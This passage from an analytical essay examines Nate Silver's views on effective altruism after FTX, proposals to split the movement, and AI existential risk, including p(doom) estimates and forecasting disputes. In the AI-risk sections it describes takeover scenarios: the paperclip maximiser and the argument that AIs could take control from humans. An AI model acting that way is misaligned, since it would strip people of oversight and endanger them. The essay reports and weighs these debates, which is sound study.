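But EAs could have seen that they depended too heavily on one man without foreseeing a crime. Silver's criticism is strongest here. He told Carroll that EAs had tied too much of their income and reputation to one founder. Suppose a charity gets half its budget from a donor who has a 10 percent chance of going broke each year. The chance that he goes broke within five years is 41 percent. Even if he is honest, the charity could keep larger reserves or limit how much it takes from him. Bankman-Fried worked in a volatile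 industry and told people they should be willing to risk ruin, so 10 percent a year would hardly have been a pessimistic guess.

He also thinks the affair should change people's opinion of EA quite a bit. EA was young, and Bankman-Fried may have been its most important source of money, so it couldn't dismiss him as bad luck the way a century-old movement with dozens of chapters could dismiss one crooked donor. Mowshowitz worries that the book makes Bankman-Fried look more central to EA than he was. He was certainly much less important to its ideas than to its budget, and the case is better evidence of how the movement chose its donors than of how it compared charities.

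### Breaking up the movement

Silver's remedy is to divide EA. He suggested to Wiblin that the people working on existential risk and those working on philanthropy might need separate organisations. He compared this to the break-up of Standard Oil, and imagined a US branch and an Oxford branch that would meet at one big conference each year. Later he proposed teams named after colours, but he described only two: a purple team that would concentrate on philanthropy and care about public relations, and a red team that would be closer to the rationalists and make free speech a core cause.

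The proposal fits the end of the book, where the Cato Institute's reviewer finds a call for pluralism, which Silver defines as preventing any single group or ideology from dominating. Silver also cited COVID, saying that large, diverse democracies such as the United States and India struggled, while Sweden, New Zealand, Israel and Taiwan did better. This does little to support his case, because by his own description Sweden let the virus spread and New Zealand closed its border. The four countries' small size may have made it easier to choose a policy and stick to it, but four successes don't show that small groups usually do well.

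Wiblin partly agreed. He recalled that some people had thought EA was too broad from the start, and said he perhaps wished it had split into more camps. That might have made it more robust and less confusing to outsiders, who can't tell whether EAs are "the poverty people" or "the AI people".

Separate groups could protect one another's reputations, and each could vet donors itself, but the vetting would have to be independent. If Bankman-Fried had funded all six teams, all six would have lost their money when FTX collapsed. Smaller organisations would also have fewer people to spare for audits and would duplicate some work. Teams competing for the same donors might be tempted to exaggerate their results.

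EA might also become less useful. Its members ask whether money for one cause would do more good in another, and that question gets harder to ask when each cause has its own organisation and staff to defend it. Silver also worries about groupthink among people working on AI risk, and would like them to hear from anthropologists, linguists and religious believers. Groupthink could easily get worse if the movement sorts itself into teams of like-minded people.

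### Effective altruism in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq, and Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, treats both as debuts for EA. She describes Anthropic's founders as researchers "steeped in the EA orbit" and notes that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

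Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, accuses Silicon Valley of taking credit for other people's work. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials years before EA had a name, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2019. Scharpf also thinks that promises to give away billions don't excuse making the money recklessly.

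She is right about who came first, but economists who find that a programme works still need someone to pay for it, and EAs have persuaded many people to do so. In 2024 Silver told Carroll that motivating billionaires to give more intelligently was one of the movement's real achievements, whether or not they called themselves EAs. Scharpf's complaint about wealth made recklessly is harder to answer, because giving the money away later doesn't undo the harm to people who bore the risk.

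Critics like Scharpf still see effective altruism as one movement, despite Silver's suggestion that it break up. Scharpf uses the same name for malaria research, a cryptocurrency fraud and an AI company. If much of the newly pledged money goes to EA organisations, they will again depend on a few fortunes from a single company. Dividing the movement into teams would give little protection against this unless the teams also found different donors.

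## How does Silver explain the turn toward AI risk, and how far does he share the worry?

Worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, seven years before GiveWell, and at first he wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. He later decided that such machines would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give them the right goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, made a similar case. In his best-known example, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips. That includes people, because their bodies contain material it can use, not because it is hostile to them. Silver told 80,000 Hours that the example is "cheeky and funny" and that people sometimes take it too literally.

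Silver mostly explains how worry about AI joined the same movement as donating malaria nets by describing who knew whom in Oxford, Berkeley and online. Those connections explain how EAs came to hear the argument about AI, but their reasons for accepting it came largely from Ord and MacAskill, the same philosophers who had been asking people to give to the global poor.

### From distant strangers to future people

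Singer had argued that a stranger's physical distance from us makes no moral difference, and Ord and MacAskill say the same about distance in time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, and that the population stays at its present size. Then about 80 trillion people are still to come, or 10,000 for each person alive now. It is hard to predict how most donations will affect them, but they can't live if humanity dies out first. Anyone who cares about them therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction.

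The most disputed step is the claim that it is good to bring more people into existence. A child who dies of malaria loses her future, but nobody is deprived when a life never starts. MacAskill thinks an extra happy life still makes the world better. According to Wiblin, Silver writes in the book that he would rather leave the question alone, and he isn't much attracted to the idea that adding people without limit is a huge improvement.

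Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. Most of that risk comes from AI, at 1 in 10, while engineered pandemics account for another 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change for about 1 in 1,000 each. These are Ord's considered guesses, not the output of a model, but a donor who accepts them will think AI about 100 times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's prospects. EAs also look for problems that few others work on. Silver agrees that AI was probably very neglected in the mid-2010s, but by 2024 he wondered whether it still was.

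Silver suggested to Wiblin that people who worry about the long-term future should think more about space exploration. Wiblin replied that most of the risk comes from AI, which would follow the colonists. In making his suggestion, Silver misquoted Ord's estimate as a 1 in 6 chance "every decade", which would give humanity an 84 percent chance of destroying itself within a century. Ord's actual estimate is 1 in 6 per century, or about 1.8 percent per decade if the risk is constant.

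The worry about AI doesn't depend on counting future people. Even a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone would mean an expected 160 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Silver can therefore leave open whether future people count and still think the danger deserves a lot of attention. But he can't avoid the practical question of whether donors know how to reduce it.

### What does 2 to 20 percent mean?

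Wiblin gave 2 to 20 percent as Silver's p(doom), and Silver didn't correct him. Heringer (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, but people disagree about what that includes. Silver told Wiblin that some would count a future in which AIs and a few chief executives hold 90 percent of the decision-making power while everyone else plays excellent video games, a prospect he also finds worrying. Someone who counts that future will have a higher p(doom) than someone who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same future.

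Such a wide range also shows how unsure Silver is. If doom means everyone dies, the top of his range implies 1.6 billion expected deaths, ten times as many as the bottom. But even the bottom is far higher than the risk most people would accept from a new drug or aircraft.

In the book, Silver splits the problem into how much AI will change the world and whether the change will be good. He measures the first with a "Technological Richter Scale", which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Inventions at each level are ten times as powerful and a tenth as common as those one level below. Post-it notes are a 6 and credit cards a low 7. Cars, electricity and the internet are 8s, inventions that might each be the most important of their century. Fire, agriculture and the printing press are 9s, and Silver includes nuclear weapons with them because they were the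 first invention that could have destroyed humanity. A 10 begins a new epoch for the whole planet, as AI would if it took control from humans.

If 9s occur about once every thousand years, as Silver told Wiblin, 10s should occur about once every ten thousand. Based on history alone, the chance of a 10 this century would be only about 1 percent. But Silver's three examples of an 8 all arrived within about 150 years, so the pace seems to have increased. A forecast for AI therefore has to depend mainly on what AI can do.

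For the second part, Silver charts how likely good and bad outcomes are at each level. Mowshowitz reports that the odds at level 10 are 50/50. If doom could happen only at level 10, and every bad outcome there counted as doom, Silver's p(doom) of 2 to 20 percent would imply a 4 to 40 percent chance that AI reaches that level. He may not have reached his range this way, since a bad outcome may fall short of doom.

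Mowshowitz is more optimistic than Silver about an AI that stops at level 8, and more pessimistic about one that reaches 10. He expects people to hand more decisions to AIs because anyone who refuses will lose to competitors who don't. He doubts that humans could stay in charge for long once their machines were more intelligent and competitive than they were. His reasoning is close to Silver's own argument that unguarded altruists get exploited. Mowshowitz also observes that most people who expect things to turn out fine are predicting that AI will never reach level 10. Bayesian Investor likewise describes the sceptics as people who expect AI to be at most an 8 this century. Such sceptics could agree with Silver about how dangerous a 10 would be and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

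### Whom does Silver trust on AI risk?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) estimated and debated the chance of various catastrophes. As Wiblin recalled, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing doom at roughly 0.2 percent, and the AI experts put it at roughly 2 percent. He was surprised that Silver, a professional forecaster, sided with the experts.

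Silver said that he usually worries about insiders, who know more than anyone else but may reason badly or have bad incentives. He made an exception for AI experts because he thinks they are close enough to the rationalists to know about the usual biases. Wiblin objected that some people may have become AI experts because they were already worried. Silver replied that surveys by the researcher Katja Grace also include engineers at AI companies who don't work on safety, and that median estimates in some of them reach 5 or 10 percent. This only partly answers Wiblin, because engineers also choose their field, and people who expect AI to be extremely powerful may be more likely to work on it.

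When Wiblin asked whether he would put more money into AI than EA donors do now, Silver said "probably more", but he feared groupthink and wanted the teams working on AI risk to hear more outside views. He had similarly complained during the pandemic that governments listened to public health experts and not to enough economists. Wiblin thought the groupthink was partly correcting itself as worry about AI spread and more kinds of people got involved.

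These two positions are in some tension. Silver set aside the superforecasters' view because, as outsiders, they knew less about AI, but a linguist or a priest would know even less. His advice makes more sense if the newcomers are there to think of problems and solutions that engineers would miss, while the experts still estimate the probabilities.

### Would it be selfish to stop?

Silver thinks temporary pauses could be reasonable, but that it would be selfish for rich people in the West to stop AI for decades. If every country were as well off as Norway, he might accept a halt and concentrate on making the good life last, but most countries are much poorer. He also worries that growth in the world economy peaked around the 1970s, and that falling birth rates will leave too few workers to support the old. Wiblin agreed that the poorest people have the most to gain from AI if it goes well.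 He added that they have almost no say, because voters in Nigeria can't influence what OpenAI does. Silver mentioned an idea from Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, of having randomly chosen citizens deliberate about such questions, as a jury does.

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on how much safer the delay makes it. Wiblin talked about reducing the risk of doom from 20 to 15 percent. If doom means extinction, that reduction would save 400 million lives in expectation. Suppose it takes ten years. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could have prevented a third of those deaths, 200 million people would die because of the delay, so it would clearly be worthwhile. If the delay lowered the risk by only two percentage points, it would save 160 million lives and do more harm than good. Silver's charge of selfishness is therefore fair against a long halt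 that achieves little, but a pause that made AI much safer would help the poor as well.

Silver also imagined a button that would permanently end AI development. His case for not pressing it depends on getting another chance in ten years. He said this was easier to believe in 2024, when people were more aware of the danger and progress in language models seemed to have slowed. He thought companies might run short of text to train on, and that going from near-human to superhuman ability could take much longer than reaching near-human ability. If AI could become uncontrollable within ten years, the second chance might come too late.

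### The two Sams

Sam Altman told Silver in 2022 that AI's benefits justified the risk of catastrophe. In the book, Silver compares him with Bankman-Fried, who had also been willing to risk the world on a bet. Silver told Wiblin he doubted that Altman would take such a bet at 50/50, though one of Silver's sources thought Altman might at 90/10. Silver also recalled Altman saying in an interview that he valued his friends and family far more than strangers. This made Silver trust him more, because a strict utilitarian wouldn't say it.

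Wiblin took Silver to mean that Altman simply makes better bets than Bankman-Fried. That would be only modestly reassuring, since a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is still 800 million expected deaths. Wiblin thought two other differences mattered more. Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while he secretly gambled with it, but Altman has said openly that AI could kill everyone, so people who object can try to regulate him. Bankman-Fried's customers also bore the losses without any share of the winnings, whereas nearly everyone stands to benefit if AI goes well.

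Silver agreed with Wiblin about Altman's openness. He rejected the suspicion, common on the American left, that everything Altman says about AI is self-serving, because he thinks people in that world mostly try to tell the truth. But a warning helps only those who can act on it, and by Wiblin's own account most of the world can't. The benefits aren't guaranteed to be shared either, as in Silver's scenario of a few powerful chief executives. Wiblin's two points show that Altman is more honest than Bankman-Fried and that his gamble is fairer to others, but not that anyone has agreed to it.

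In Silver's experience, rich Riverians want to win and to prove people wrong, and they use money to keep score. He doesn't think greed drives people like Altman, and he guessed that multiplying such a person's wealth by ten might make him only 5 percent happier. Wanting to win is not a reassuring motive in a race to build the most powerful AI. Silver thinks Altman's choices matter more than one person's would in a more open competition, because so few companies are competing. He also thinks OpenAI's engineers have a kind of silent vote, since they can leave.

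### The forecast about forecasters

In July 2024 Silver predicted that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters. Cowen, who was interviewing him, predicted two or three. They returned to the question a year later in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (2025). Silver thought his prediction was still "probably about right", and rated the past year's progress in AI as slightly disappointing, at the 40th percentile of what he had expected. Cowen now predicted one to two years.

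Silver and Cowen disagreed about what makes forecasting hard. AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Silver thought that companies had partly been teaching to the test. Unlike a maths problem, he argued, politics and markets keep changing as people react to one another. He added that language models were still very bad at poker. He also doubted that a model could learn good judgement by copying it. He can imitate his partner's eye for art, he said, but that probably limits him to a B+, and a B+ trader often loses money. Cowen was less impressed by superforecasters, who he thought "just have good methods". He suspected that five of them could write those methods into a five-page prompt and get the next model to their level.

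Cowen's predicted dates for AI matching the superforecasters end in mid-2027, and Silver's begin in 2034. If AI matches them by Cowen's deadline, even Silver's earliest date will be more than six years too late.

Silver holds other forecasters to a strict standard. He told Wiblin that the 2016 election alone was enough to discredit a model that gave Trump a 0.1 percent chance, compared with one that gave him 29 percent. Silver attached no probability to his own prediction. But if he thought AI had a 5 percent chance of catching up by mid-2027 and Cowen thought it had a 60 percent chance, AI catching up in time would favour Cowen's forecast over Silver's by 12 to 1.

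That would mean Silver had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at a skill he knows well. It wouldn't settle whether his p(doom) is right, because he could misjudge when AI will become very capable and still be right about how dangerous it would be.

### "Way too fast"

Silver's other predictions in 2025 were less definite. In ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon, a 25 percent chance that it does so over one to three decades, and a 50 percent chance that it is more important than the internet or the car but doesn't fundamentally reshape how people deal with one another. These aren't a new p(doom), because they are estimates of how much AI will change, not of whether people will survive. He told Cowen the same summer that he had become less convinced an "intelligence explosion" was coming,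 and had perhaps never believed in one. He also told ChinaTalk that AI companies weren't putting much effort into working out what the world would look like in five or ten years.

Silver's tone changed in 2026. Early in the year he published a newsletter article called "The singularity won't be gentle", a title that contradicts the title of Altman's 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver introduced a conversation with the writer Jasmine Sun by remarking on how out of touch Silicon Valley had become with the rest of the country's concerns.

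On 24 November, Silver (2026) posted a passage from a new article, "AI is moving way too fast". He called the situation "increasingly unhinged" and said it seemed insane that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing toward "recursive superintelligence", meaning AI that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people. He said the labs lacked "a confident plan to control it", let alone to make it serve broader human interests.

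This is consistent with what he said in 2024. He had always allowed for short pauses, and his case against a long halt assumed that people would have time to change their minds. He could think that a halt of several decades would be selfish and still think that the labs are moving recklessly.

The passage doesn't include a probability, and Silver's stronger language isn't enough to infer one. Wiblin gave Silver's range as 2 to 20 percent without mentioning a deadline. If the range covered a catastrophe at any time, learning that powerful AI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2045 wouldn't by itself change it. The range should go up if Silver thinks the labs now have too little time to make AI safe, or if he has become more confident that superintelligence is possible.
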